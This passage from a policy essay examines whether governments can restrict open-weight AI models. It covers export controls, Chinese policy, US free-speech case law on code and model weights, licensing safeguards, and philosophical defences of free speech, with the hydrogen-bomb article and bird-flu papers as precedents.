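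The case of Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, shows the limits of the Entity List. The company was already on the list when Hugging Face used its model. The listing makes it harder for Z.ai to buy American technology, but hasn't stopped it from publishing models or Americans from downloading them. By September, according to an American developer cited in the House report, Z.ai's newest model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from the public in April.

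Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The best chokepoints come before publication. A government can limit the chips that a foreign laboratory needs to train its next model. If its constitution allows, it can also require its own developers to test a model or get a licence before publishing the weights.

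After a model is released, a government can influence businesses more easily than criminals. It can forbid its own agencies to use the model, make cloud companies stop offering it, and fine firms that build it into products. These measures matter more for very large models such as Kimi K3, because few people have the equipment to run one privately. But people could still use the model through foreign hosts, or buy or rent the chips to run it themselves. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* suggests that any model, including Chinese ones, should have to pass safety tests before companies may sell it in the United States. This would protect customers from unsafe products, but an attacker could still use a model that isn't on sale. Testing can prevent misuse only if the developer's own government enforces it before release, which is why Amodei thinks China would have to take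 part.

Smugglers get around chip controls too. Gomes cites an American case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. He also argues that restricting models without offering an alternative can push users from monitored services to unmonitored ones. He proposes building checks into chips to verify what kind of work they are doing. These checks would cover models that are already public, but only when they run on new chips. They would also put a small part of Bostrom's surveillance system inside every new machine, so they would need strict limits on what the chips reveal and to whom.

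### China's undecided policy

American restrictions would achieve much more if China restricted its models too. Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open models, and their government could stop them. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks Beijing hasn't decided how to balance development and security for open models. Chinese policy regularly demands both. In a speech in Shanghai on 17 July, President Xi Jinping called for China to "encourage open source and openness", but Webster points out that he also called for AI to remain secure and controllable.

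So far the balance has favoured openness. Open models have brought Chinese technology into workplaces around the world and helped Chinese start-ups attract investors and staff. They also put pressure on American companies' prices at a time when Chinese companies lack the chips to serve every customer themselves. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change this, because the government already monitors the platforms a dissident would need to reach many people. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are more likely to. Uren also expects Beijing to lose patience with companies that publish ever more powerful models with removable safeguards.

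China shows signs of moving towards control. Reports in July suggested that Beijing was considering export limits on open models, and the commerce ministry's October draft would restrict some AI technology, though it exempts what is already public. If China stopped its companies from publishing stronger models, developers elsewhere could still publish them, and everyone who had downloaded Kimi K3 would still have it.

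## Whether publishing an AI model is legally protected speech

A government has its best chance of controlling an open model before anyone publishes the weights. In the United States, restricting publication may conflict with the First Amendment, which bars laws "abridging the freedom of speech". If publishing weights is speech, requiring a licence to do it is a prior restraint, which judges presume is unconstitutional. Otherwise, Congress can regulate weights much as it regulates pesticides or aircraft parts. The Supreme Court has not settled whether publishing weights is speech. The nearest precedents are four cases about computer code, all from regional federal appeals courts, whose rulings bind only the federal courts in their region.

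### From encryption to printable guns

Daniel Bernstein, the student who challenged the encryption controls, had written a program called Snuffle. He wanted to publish its source code, the text that programmers write and read, and a paper about it. The State Department refused permission for both, so Bernstein sued. A trial judge ruled that the paper and the source code were speech, and thought the same of object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, also ruled for Bernstein, but only on source code. The panel treated source code as expression because cryptographers used it to state ideas precisely and check each other's work. Judge Nelson dissented, calling encryption code a building tool whose purpose was to encrypt messages.

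The ruling isn't binding because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. Before they could rule, the government settled and let Bernstein post the paper and the code, according to law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2024) in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. Rozenshtein thinks people are wrong to sum up the case as "code is speech", because he reads the panel as holding only that something can be code and still be speech.

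Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, challenged the same export rules because he wanted to post encryption code on a website to show how computers work. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers exchange ideas in it, much as musicians communicate through scores that most people can't read. The court didn't ask whether Junger's readers would use his code to exchange ideas. The code's function would matter only later, when judges decided whether the government had a good enough reason for its rule. The court sent the case back to the trial judge without deciding whether the export rules were constitutional, but its decision on source code still binds federal courts in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee.

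In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit held that computer code can be speech but upheld an order against Eric Corley for posting it. Corley had published a program for unlocking the encryption on DVDs, in both source and object code, and film studios sued him under a copyright law that forbids distributing such tools. The court said that commands to a computer are never speech, that what a program communicates to an ordinary user may be, and that code one programmer shows another generally is. Both forms of Corley's code therefore qualified as speech. The court upheld the order because the law applied to the program for its ability to unlock discs, regardless of any ideas it conveyed. The decision still binds federal courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont.

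The most recent case involves Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes files that let anyone with a 3D printer make a single-shot plastic pistol with no serial number. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to give such files to people in the state who aren't registered or licensed gun manufacturers. The company argued that the law violated its freedom of speech and that the First Amendment protects all computer code.

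In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Krause (2026) rejected that argument for the Third Circuit on 12 February. Code can be speech, but whoever claims protection must show that the restricted use of the code involves communicating ideas. The First Amendment doesn't cover purely functional code. Krause thought Junger's comparison with music failed because playing a score always expresses something, whereas code can make a machine do a task without expressing anything. She preferred a comparison with aeronautical charts, which courts have treated as products even though they contain information. She added that laws against distributing destructive viruses or ransomware don't automatically violate the rights of the programmers who write such code.

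The Third Circuit did not decide whether the gun files are speech. The company lost because its complaint listed file formats without explaining what the files communicated or how people used them, and it had declined the trial judge's offer to let it add those details.

On 10 August, Defense Distributed's lawyers asked the Supreme Court to review the decision. Blackman and Flores (2026) argue in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* that the appeals courts now contradict each other. In the Sixth Circuit, a judge considers what code does only after accepting that it is speech, while in the Third Circuit a judge may use the code's function to decide that it isn't speech. According to the Supreme Court's docket, *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026), New Jersey had until 11 September to respond. If the Court refused to hear the case, both rules would remain in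 force, so a developer could have a better claim to publish code in Ohio than in Pennsylvania.

### The Third Circuit's test applied to weights

Krause gives five factors for deciding whether code is speech. The table applies them to Bernstein's program and to a large open-weight model such as Kimi K3.

| Factor | Bernstein's source code | A large model's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Technical nature of the code | Text that programmers can read | Billions or trillions of numbers that nobody can read |
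| How people use it | They read it, check it and run it | Most run it, and some retrain or study it |
| Who communicates with whom | One cryptographer with others | Mainly a developer with other people's computers |
| Purpose | To explain a method and to encrypt messages | To answer questions and carry out tasks |
| What it communicates | A way of encrypting messages | Very little until a computer runs it |

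By this test, a company that publishes weights so that customers can run the model has a weak claim to protection. A university laboratory that publishes them so that others can check an experiment has a better one, because the Third Circuit looks at the particular use. But a criminal could download the laboratory's weights as easily as the company's. The government could let laboratories send weights to each other but forbid them to post the weights publicly. That would protect most scientific discussion, though it would exclude independent researchers unknown to any laboratory.

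Weights also do not fit neatly into the categories of source and object code, because they are data that another program reads and multiplies, not a list of commands. A developer could borrow Defense Distributed's description of its own files as "mere information stores" that do nothing by themselves. Krause accepted that design files might not fit either category, but she did not accept that calling something information is enough to make it speech.

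### Kerr's padlock

Rozenshtein reached a similar conclusion about weights two years before the Third Circuit's decision. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the source code of a small model, but even a skilled engineer can't find meaning in its weights by reading them. People share weights mainly so that machines can run them. In his view, code is speech only when its expressive role outweighs its practical one, and weights fall well short of that. He generally supports open models and thinks governments should encourage them, but he doesn't think the Constitution requires it.

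He relies partly on an argument that Orin Kerr, another law professor, made against the *Junger* decision. Suppose you invented a padlock and want to explain to a friend how it works. You could write a description, but your friend would learn more if you handed over a lock to take apart. By the Sixth Circuit's reasoning, the lock would then be speech because it conveys ideas about itself so well. The same reasoning would cover everything else, including crimes. Robbing a bank can teach someone how to rob a bank, but nobody has a First Amendment right to do it. Kerr concludes that a thing doesn't become speech merely by conveying information about itself, because otherwise the law could no longer distinguish speech from conduct.

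This is a good argument against the Sixth Circuit's general rule. It is less effective against the Bernstein panel's reasoning, which relied on evidence that cryptographers were already using source code to explain methods to each other. It also weakens the scientific case for publishing weights, because a researcher who studies a model's weights to find out how it works learns mostly about that model, much like someone taking the padlock apart.

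The fact that nobody can read weights matters less than Rozenshtein suggests. Nobody can read the numbers in a music file either, but a ban on sharing music files would restrict speech, because a computer turns the numbers back into a song. Rozenshtein agrees that the government likewise couldn't ban the sale of a video game, even though he doesn't think the game's object code is speech. The better distinction is that a music file always produces the song that the musicians recorded, whereas weights produce answers that nobody wrote in advance, so publishing weights is more like supplying a machine for producing text than supplying a text.

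He considers the objection that weights are scientific data, which people can't easily read in raw form either. He answers that people use weights mainly to make a computer do something, and only rarely as a description of the world. The First Amendment would apply, he says, if someone published weights as a protest, for example against AI regulation. The government could still win if it had an important reason unrelated to the protest and restricted no more than necessary.

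### Arguments for protection

By contrast, an essay in Lawfare argues that language models should be treated as "pure speech", the most protected kind, because of what they are made of and how developers make them, though it concedes that this is contestable. Its argument would also protect models unevenly, since a model trained on essays would have a stronger claim than one trained on the genomes of viruses. That would suit a government worried about pathogens, but a general model learns from both kinds of data, and a judge can't easily separate the parameters learned from novels from those learned from biology.

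The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group that represented Bernstein, responded to the shutdown of Fable 5 by restating its principle that code is speech. EFF argued on 18 June 2026 that limits on AI models raise the same constitutional problems as the limits on encryption did. It reasoned that activists, inventors and ordinary people need these tools to express themselves, so taking the tools away restricts expression. EFF also objected to what it saw as arbitrary treatment of one company. It accepted that the real risks of cyberattack might eventually justify limited rules, and did not claim that all regulation is unconstitutional.

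The encryption cases support this position less than EFF implies. One has no legal force, and in another the court never decided whether the rules were valid. They also concerned people who wanted to publish code, whereas Anthropic wanted to keep Fable's weights secret and sell access to the model. EFF's argument about tools fits the June case much better. It doesn't depend on treating code as speech, since a government that banned printing presses would restrict speech even though a press is only a machine.

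Preston Byrne, a technology lawyer, has made the related claim that the user of a language model is both speaker and listener. A user speaks through the model when asking it to improve a campaign leaflet and listens when asking it to explain a law, and often does both in the same conversation. If he is right, a court doesn't have to decide whether a machine can speak, because every exchange has a person with rights on at least one side.

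### Publishing, using and receiving

These arguments concern three different rights. A developer may claim a right to publish weights, a user may claim a right to use a model, and a reader may claim a right to receive the model's output. A court could recognise any one of them without recognising the others.

A law against publishing weights affects developers most. It need not affect users much, because most people use models that run on a company's servers and don't handle the weights themselves. Rozenshtein accepts that such a law might violate users' rights if it stopped them from using models. Most users would struggle to show this while hosted models are available. It would be easier for Alex Gladstein's dissident, who can't safely use a hosted model, or for an American lawyer who must keep clients' secrets. But such users can still run weaker models privately, and a court might find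 that sufficient.

The June order restricted the use of Fable 5. Anthropic could still publish papers about the model, and the order didn't forbid any particular answer, but it cut off access to the whole model for foreigners and, in practice, for Americans too. Foreigners abroad would have had difficulty suing, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign citizens outside the country have no rights under the American Constitution. American users had a better argument. One company, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Fable and its output are "informational materials". The Harvard Law Review essay explains that American sanctions law exempts such materials to protect free access to information. But the Commerce Department had used a different law, which has no such exemption.

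Output is the most complicated of the three. In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), Peter Salib argues that a model's words are nobody's speech, because no person with rights is communicating them. Salib would still give them some protection, as the law does for loudspeakers and listening, which help people communicate. Under his approach, the government could regulate a model more freely than a newspaper, but still within limits.

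EFF had argued for fuller protection in a court brief in August 2025. It said that a developer makes expressive choices when it selects training data and rewards some answers over others, and that the user's instructions also shape the result. It added that people have a right to receive speech even when the speaker has no right to say it. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, points to violent video games, which the Supreme Court protected in 2011. A game is still speech even though the player's choices determine what happens in it. AEI's *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs* concludes that expression doesn't have to come directly from a human as long as it communicates something.

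Courts have mostly avoided the issue. According to *The Listener's First Amendment*, the judge in *Garcia*, a lawsuit against a chatbot company, expressly left open whether the chatbot's output was speech, and the court in *Walters*, a defamation case, never reached the question. The *Garcia* judge drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice*, where she questioned whether algorithm-generated content reflects the human judgment that the First Amendment protects. The article argues that judges have focused too much on the speaker, even though the law has protected listeners separately for half a century.

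The form of a munitions-grade model's answer affects whether the law protects it as speech. If a model writes an exploit and sends it straight to a target, the code is a command to a computer, and the Second Circuit says such commands are never speech. A plain-language explanation of how a virus evades the immune system has a stronger claim to protection because it is information for a person. The law could therefore leave the government freer to block help with hacking than help with biological weapons, although a pandemic could be far worse than a cyberattack. Judges could avoid that result by giving the government's case more weight when the danger is greater.

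None of these rights applies against a private company. The First Amendment restrains the government, so Anthropic may refuse a biology question or close an account for almost any reason. A virologist who objects to Fable's safeguards has to persuade Anthropic or find another supplier. The virologist might have a First Amendment claim if officials had ordered the refusal, because the government can't avoid the amendment's limits by getting a company to act for it.

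### What the government would have to prove

If a court decided that publishing weights is speech, it would still have to judge the government's reasons for restricting it. How strictly it judged them would depend largely on what the law targeted.

| Status of the release | Test | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Not speech | Rational basis | A reasonable link between the law and a legitimate aim |
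| Speech, but the law targets what the model can do | Intermediate scrutiny | An important aim unrelated to suppressing ideas, and little unnecessary restriction of speech |
| Speech, and the law targets what the model expresses | Strict scrutiny | A compelling aim, and no less restrictive way to achieve it |

A law might forbid anyone to publish a model's weights if tests show that the model can break into well-defended computers. If weights aren't speech, courts would almost certainly uphold the law. They would probably uphold it under intermediate scrutiny too, provided the government had evidence that the danger was real and that publication increased it. Under strict scrutiny, the government would also have to explain why a milder restriction wouldn't work. The developer could argue for publishing after removing the dangerous ability, or after a delay in which software makers repaired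 the flaws the model had found. If criminals already had equally good models, the law would be hard to defend under either test, because banning another one would protect nobody. Evidence about marginal risk would therefore matter in court as well as in policy debates.

A law against publishing models that generate criticism of the president would be quite different, because its purpose would be to suppress opinions. It should fail even if weights aren't generally speech, since the government would be regulating a product to control what people can read.

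Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* expects courts to accept a carefully limited safety law. It defends a bill that would block a model's release only if the developer couldn't certify that the model was unlikely to help cause mass casualties or similar harm. The bill targets what weights do, and courts have upheld such restrictions even on source code, which is easier to call expression. Barthold (2026), of the think tank TechFreedom, is more sceptical about regulation. He argues in *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* that most current proposals, such as bans on AI companions for minors and broad bans on expert advice from AI, restrict content and would fail strict scrutiny. These bans regulate conversation, so the two positions are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*,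 thinks Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government little room to regulate open models.

A licensing law has a further difficulty, because it stops publication before anyone has done harm. American law normally lets people speak and punishes them afterwards if they break the law. Courts have made rare exceptions, as in 1979, when a judge temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. Punishment afterwards works badly for model weights. A fine might deter a large company, but it can't retrieve a published file, and the person who uses the file in an attack may be anonymous or abroad. This is a strong reason to allow some control before publication, but not to let officials decide without justifying their decisions.

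Protecting weights as speech would thus leave much of the dispute unresolved. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court treated training and expert advice as speech, yet upheld a ban on giving them to foreign terrorist organisations, even for peaceful purposes. A narrow ban on helping people make pathogens could survive by similar reasoning. If a court ruled that weights aren't speech, the government would still need authority from Congress and would have to persuade voters that the restriction was wise. It also couldn't restrict a company's products as revenge for the company's opinions.

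Mowshowitz doubts that judges would have the final say. He expects officials to work around, override or ignore any ruling on AI that they find unacceptable enough, and thinks the government already does many unconstitutional things. He may be right about how officials would behave, but a government that ignored the courts to control AI would give up one of the main protections against its own misuse of AI. It would be much safer to write a law that judges could accept, and to do so before an emergency tempts anyone to defy them.

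### How European law would ask the question

European judges would probably spend less time on whether weights are speech. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to "receive and impart information and ideas", and the European Court of Human Rights has applied it to the means of communication as well as the content. In 2012 the court ruled against Turkey for blocking all of Google Sites, a web-hosting service, because of one offending page. But Article 10 also allows restrictions on expression for reasons that include national security, public safety and the prevention of crime. A government must show that its restriction has a clear basis in law, serves one of those aims and is "necessary in a democratic society", which in practice means proportionate to the danger. The Convention doesn't forbid prior restraints outright, though the court examines them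 with particular care. A European challenge to a licence requirement for publishing weights would therefore depend mainly on the evidence of danger, the breadth of the rule and the chance to appeal. A court could strike down a ban on all large open models but uphold a ban on models that tests had shown to give dangerous help with pathogens.

### Licensing as though weights were speech

Legislators don't have to wait for the Supreme Court to decide whether model weights are speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) accepts that the question is unsettled but argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections anyway. These would give the system a better chance of surviving if courts later decided that weights are speech. Even if courts decided otherwise, the protections would make it harder for officials to favour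 a friendly company or delay a critic's model indefinitely.

The Supreme Court required protections of this sort in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), when it struck down a system under which cinemas needed a censor's approval before showing a film. The Court held that a censor who wants to stop a film must prove the case to a judge, that any ban before the judge rules must be brief, and that the judge must decide promptly. In other cases it has required licensing rules to have narrow and definite standards, so that officials can't refuse whatever they dislike. The State Department's old controls on encryption had none of these protections, and the Bernstein panel objected to similar gaps in the Commerce Department's later rules.

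A system for weights could use the same principles. The law could name the abilities that might block a release, such as designing a more contagious virus, and specify how to test for them. A developer would submit its results, and the agency would have 30 days to approve the release or ask a court to stop it. The agency would have to present its evidence, in private if publishing it would help attackers, and the judge would have another 30 days to rule. A refused developer would know the reason, and a developer of a harmless model would wait up to 30 days if the agency approved the release, or up to 60 if the agency wrongly took the case to court.

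Secrecy would defeat much of the purpose, because nobody can check whether officials apply a standard fairly without knowing what it is. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, pointed out in October that the administration had not published the framework for its review of new models, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered. Conner calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system, although the White House describes it as voluntary.

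Some existing protections for speech would not suit model weights. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that export rules exempt software already in wide circulation, partly out of respect for free access to information. The exemption makes sense for a textbook program, because controlling something everyone has is pointless. Applied to munitions-grade weights, it would reward developers for publishing before they asked permission.

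Deadlines are also riskier for weights than for films. If a censor misses a deadline and an illegal film reaches cinemas, a court can still stop later showings, but nobody can recall a dangerous model once it is published. Testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons may take longer than 30 days, and judges would depend on experts who may disagree. A reasonable compromise would give the agency more time only if it convinced a judge that it had found a specific danger and was investigating quickly. The developer should be able to respond to the agency's evidence, and the judge should be able to refuse the extension.

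## Whether the moral reasons for free speech extend to AI models

Judges have to decide whether a constitution protects the publication of an AI model's weights. Legislators and voters also need to know why speech deserves special protection. In a free society every restriction needs a reason, but a principle of free speech demands more. It rules out some reasons completely, such as a wish to keep people from hearing an unpopular opinion, so it can protect speech even when that speech does harm. If the principle covers AI models, a government needs a better case for restricting one than for restricting a pesticide.

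Whether the moral reasons for free speech extend to AI models may depend on what someone does with the model. A developer may publish the weights, a student may use the model to understand and write about a budget, and a criminal may use it to break into a hospital's computers. Philosophers have defended free speech as a way to find the truth, as something voters need, and as a matter of respect for people's ability to make up their own minds. These defences don't apply equally to all three cases.

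### Finding the truth

Mill accepted a register for buyers of poison, but he allowed no such precautions against opinions. In chapter II of *On Liberty* he gives four reasons not to silence an opinion. A silenced opinion may be true, and whoever silences it assumes they can't be wrong. A false opinion often contains part of the truth. Even if the accepted opinion is completely true, people will hold it as a prejudice unless somebody contests it, and in time they may forget what it means.

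Mill expected the objection that governments levy taxes and fight wars on judgments that may be mistaken, so they should also be able to suppress opinions they judge harmful. He answered that people may act on a belief while others remain free to refute it, but they may not forbid the refutation, because the freedom to refute a belief is what justifies relying on it.

By this reasoning, a ban on publishing munitions-grade weights is more like a tax than censorship. The government acts on its belief that the model is dangerous, and anyone may still argue that the belief is wrong. Officials don't have to declare any opinion false, since an exploit is dangerous because it works.

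Mill thought that people could dispute an opinion's usefulness as much as its truth, and they can dispute a model's danger in the same way. But if only officials and the developer can test the model, critics can hardly refute what they say about it. Mill's argument therefore gives independent researchers a strong claim to test a restricted model and publish what they find, though it doesn't follow that the developer may give the weights to everyone.

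Mill's argument applies most directly to people who use a model to help them think. A voter who asks for the best case against her own view is doing what Mill recommends. A law that barred models from arguing for an unpopular view would be censorship in his sense. Mill also thought that mental powers, like muscles, improve only with use. He thought it would be a considerable loss to replace people with automatons, even if the automatons could build houses, fight battles and say prayers. Someone who copies a model's opinion without examining it gets little of the benefit Mill had in mind, which is a reason to teach people to argue with models rather than take the models away.

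Mill gave actions much less freedom than opinions, so a criminal who breaks into a hospital's computers can't appeal to chapter II. Words that lead to harm are a harder case, which Mill discusses at the start of chapter III. He thought a newspaper may print the opinion that corn-dealers (grain merchants) starve the poor, but the law may punish someone who says the same thing to an excited mob outside a corn-dealer's house, or who hands it round the mob on a placard. Newspaper readers have time to hear a reply, whereas the mob may act at once.

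Publishing model weights doesn't fit either case in Mill's corn-dealer example, where someone prints an opinion in a newspaper or delivers it to an angry mob outside a corn-dealer's house. The developer isn't urging anyone to attack. But the weights reach peaceful users and would-be attackers at the same time, and the developer can't recall them if an attack seems likely. A published reply can't stop an exploit from running either, though it might persuade someone that corn-dealers are innocent.

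### What voters need to hear

*Free Speech and Its Relation to Self-Government* (Alexander Meiklejohn, 1948) defends free speech on the grounds that voters need it. Its example is the town meeting, where citizens discuss roads and schools before they vote. The moderator may decide who speaks next and stop a speaker who wanders off the subject, but may not stop anyone because their view seems false or dangerous. Meiklejohn wanted to ensure that "everything worth saying shall be said", even if some citizens did not speak.

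He allowed no exceptions to free speech in public debate, even in wartime. He attacked the Supreme Court's 1919 rule that the government may punish words that create a "clear and present danger" of serious harm, because he thought a country in danger most needs to hear every side. But he thought the state could limit speech that served private interests much as it limits property, provided it followed fair procedures. He denied that commercial radio deserved First Amendment protection, because its business was making money.

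By this standard, a citizen who asks a model how a proposed pension law would affect her would have a strong claim, and the company that sells access to the model a weak one, because Meiklejohn cared more about the minds of the hearers than the words of the speakers. He also thought it wasn't enough for scholars or administrators to know the truth if voters didn't. This counts against the arrangement of June 2026, when selected institutions could use a frontier model that the public could not, to the extent that such models help people judge public policy.

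Voters have much less need for the weights. To judge a policy on AI, they need to know what the models can do, who has them and how the government uses them. They can learn much of this from published tests, and most people would learn nothing from the weights, which are a file of numbers. Using a model to commit a crime, such as robbing a bank, is not part of public debate.

Three years after Hiroshima, Meiklejohn also wrote that "atomic" and "bacteriological" research for military use might make it necessary to restrict what scholars may study, and that such restrictions wouldn't violate the First Amendment. He took no final position, but the suggestion is striking from someone who wanted *Mein Kampf* and Lenin's books to be freely sold.

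According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, critics think Meiklejohn undervalued nonpolitical speech. To claim protection under his theory, a novelist who writes with an AI model would have to explain how the novel helps people vote. Meiklejohn later argued that voters need literature, philosophy and science to judge well. That argument protects the novelist, but it also makes dangerous scientific research harder to exclude.

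### Persuading people and equipping them

T. M. Scanlon's *A Theory of Freedom of Expression* (1972) focuses on the people who receive speech. Scanlon thought that autonomous people decide for themselves what to believe and which reasons to act on, so they couldn't accept a state that decided which arguments they were fit to hear. He concluded that two kinds of harm can't justify restricting expression: the harm people suffer by coming to believe something false, and the harm people do because the expression convinced them that an act was worth doing. He called this the Millian Principle.

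The principle doesn't cover harm that speech causes by giving people the means to act. An argument that robbing banks is right gives listeners a reason they can accept or reject, while revealing the combination to the safe helps a robber who has already decided. Scanlon imagines a misanthropic inventor who discovers how anyone could make nerve gas at home from common materials. Scanlon says the law may stop the inventor from handing out the recipe, just as it may stop him from handing out cans of the gas. The recipe can cause harm even if it is true and doesn't persuade anyone to kill.

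Teaching notes published by MIT OpenCourseWare raise the question of whether someone who advises a bank robber is less responsible than the driver of the getaway car. Sometimes the adviser is more responsible, for example after spending a month talking a reluctant friend into the crime. But Scanlon's principle is about which reasons a state may use for restricting speech, and it doesn't have to measure blame. A state that punishes persuasion must decide which arguments its citizens may hear, but it can punish people for supplying stolen keys without making that decision. Scanlon later decided the principle was too strict, partly because it would make laws against misleading advertisements hard to justify, but the difference between persuading people and equipping them doesn't depend on the strict version.

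For AI, this means officials should have to explain how they expect a model to do harm. The fear that it will persuade people to join an extremist party doesn't justify banning the weights, but the principle allows a ban if officials fear the model will write exploits for people who already want to attack. Ordinary conversation with a model has a strong claim to protection because it gives the user reasons to weigh, which a model doesn't do when it breaks into a computer.

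Allowing a ban is not the same as justifying one, because a ban also takes away the model's benefits.

### The recipe and the library

Advocates of open models might compare a model to a library that happens to contain a weapon recipe. Few people would close a library because a patient reader could learn from its books how to build a weapon. A munitions-grade model partly resembles both the recipe and the library, but it can do things that neither can.

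| | Scanlon's recipe | A library | A munitions-grade model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main use | Making nerve gas | Learning almost anything | Learning and doing many kinds of work |
| Who finds and combines the information | The inventor | The reader | Largely the model |
| Help when something goes wrong | None | Perhaps another book | Advice on the particular problem |
| Who carries out the attack | The reader | The reader | The user, or sometimes the model in a cyberattack |
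| Removing the dangerous part | Leaves nothing | Means locking up some books | Is partly possible on a hosted service, but unreliable once the weights are public |

For cyberattacks, a model can be more dangerous than Scanlon's recipe for nerve gas. If it finds a flaw, writes the exploit and runs it, it is closer to a can of the gas. For biological weapons, it may be less dangerous than the recipe, because the user still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Scanlon's example is easy to judge because the recipe is simple and anyone can follow it. With a model, we need experiments, rather than a theory of free speech, to find out how close it brings an unskilled person to success.

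The library comparison is a good argument against taking away a whole model when it is possible to block only the dangerous help. A hosted service can block that help, although its filters make mistakes. Published weights are more like an encyclopedia with a nerve gas recipe on a page that no one can reliably remove. Banning the encyclopedia would deprive millions of readers of a valuable book, but publishing it would give the recipe to anyone who wants to poison people. The right decision depends on the marginal risk of publishing and on whether readers can use another encyclopedia that is nearly as good.

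### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 an American judge had to decide whether the magazine *The Progressive* could publish an article that explained how a hydrogen bomb works and made an argument about public policy. Howard Morland, the freelance writer who had worked out the explanation, and the magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, wanted to show that official secrecy prevented an informed debate and didn't keep the country safe. In February the magazine sent the article to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical details. The department said parts of it were secret and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

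In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren blocked publication of the technical passages of an article about the hydrogen bomb while the case continued, but allowed the rest to appear. Some of the withheld information was already public in scattered places, but Warren found that nobody had published a correct description of the American design. He thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and build a hydrogen bomb sooner, though he didn't consider it a do-it-yourself guide, because building one takes a large industry and many skilled people. He saw no reason the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

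Knoll and Morland had a better answer to that point than Warren allowed. They were arguing that the secrecy system didn't work, and the details were part of their evidence. A summary saying that an outsider had worked out the secret would have been much less convincing, because readers couldn't have checked it. Someone who claims that a company's safeguards don't work has the same problem. But reviewers can check such evidence without making it public. Warren offered to appoint a panel of two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a lawyer or retired judge, all with security clearance, to look for a compromise. The two sides didn't agree to the panel, and he issued the order the same day.

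Warren's main reason was what he called the "disparity of risk". If he wrongly blocked the article, a later court could correct the mistake, but nobody could undo a nuclear war. The argument applies to model weights too, since a developer can publish them later but can't recall them. But if any chance of catastrophe were enough by itself, however small, officials could block a physics textbook, so the government should also have to show that the danger is reasonably likely. Warren was also too confident that people can always undo the harm censorship does, since overthrowing a dictator doesn't bring back the people the dictator killed.

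The secret lasted about six months. Other newspapers published the information and the government abandoned the case, according to First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*. Morland's article appeared in November. Knoll told The Harvard Crimson that the case had cost the magazine $150,000, with more bills to come. An order against one publisher does little once others can work out the same information, though the legal fight can still ruin the publisher. The government's decision to abandon the case doesn't show that publication was safe. Someone who downloads a model that writes exploits needs only a computer to use it, whereas building a bomb from the article still required a factory.

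### The bird flu papers

The Federation of American Scientists had warned Warren that genetic engineering might produce a similar conflict, over methods too dangerous to publish and policies the public needed to discuss. That conflict arose in 2011, after Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin and Ron Fouchier's in Rotterdam had each made a form of H5N1 bird flu that could spread between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for humans. In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the American government, recommended publishing the papers without the details that would let others repeat the experiments.

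The board had no power to enforce this. Fouchier's team "grudgingly agreed" to revise its paper, according to *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*, by CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. The journals *Science* and *Nature* held the papers back. Scientific American reports that they accepted the idea of leaving details out, but only if the government created a way to share those details with researchers who needed them. Some researchers had good reasons to want the details, because if they knew which mutations help the virus spread, they could look for those mutations in wild birds and prepare.

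In March 2012 the board examined revised versions of the papers and changed its advice. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after further scientific review and revision, according to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012). In April, as Akst reports in *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Gov’t*, the director of the National Institutes of Health and the health secretary agreed that both papers should be published in full, and both were.

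The reversal doesn't prove the board was wrong in December, because the papers had changed and the board had more evidence. Kawaoka said new data about the virus in the wild had helped clarify the threat. Scientists had to wait some months, but the delay gave the board a chance to change its mind, which immediate publication would not have done. An expert panel can make a decision better informed, but the decision may still be controversial. One-third of the board still opposed publishing Fouchier's methods.

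The board's advice carried weight partly because the government had paid for both studies, as CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* notes. The day before the board announced its new advice, the government introduced a policy for reviewing dangerous research before scientists have results to publish. A private AI laboratory doesn't depend on a research grant and can publish weights without a journal, so a government would need a law or an agreement to have the same influence over it.

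The flu papers also had a stronger case for protection as free speech than model weights do, because they made claims about nature that other scientists could test and dispute, and weights make no such claims. Mill wanted to protect that kind of debate. A paper that explains how a model works, or shows that its safeguards fail, also makes testable claims, and it should have the same protection as other science unless it also gives readers a usable weapon.

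### Where the free-speech argument still has force

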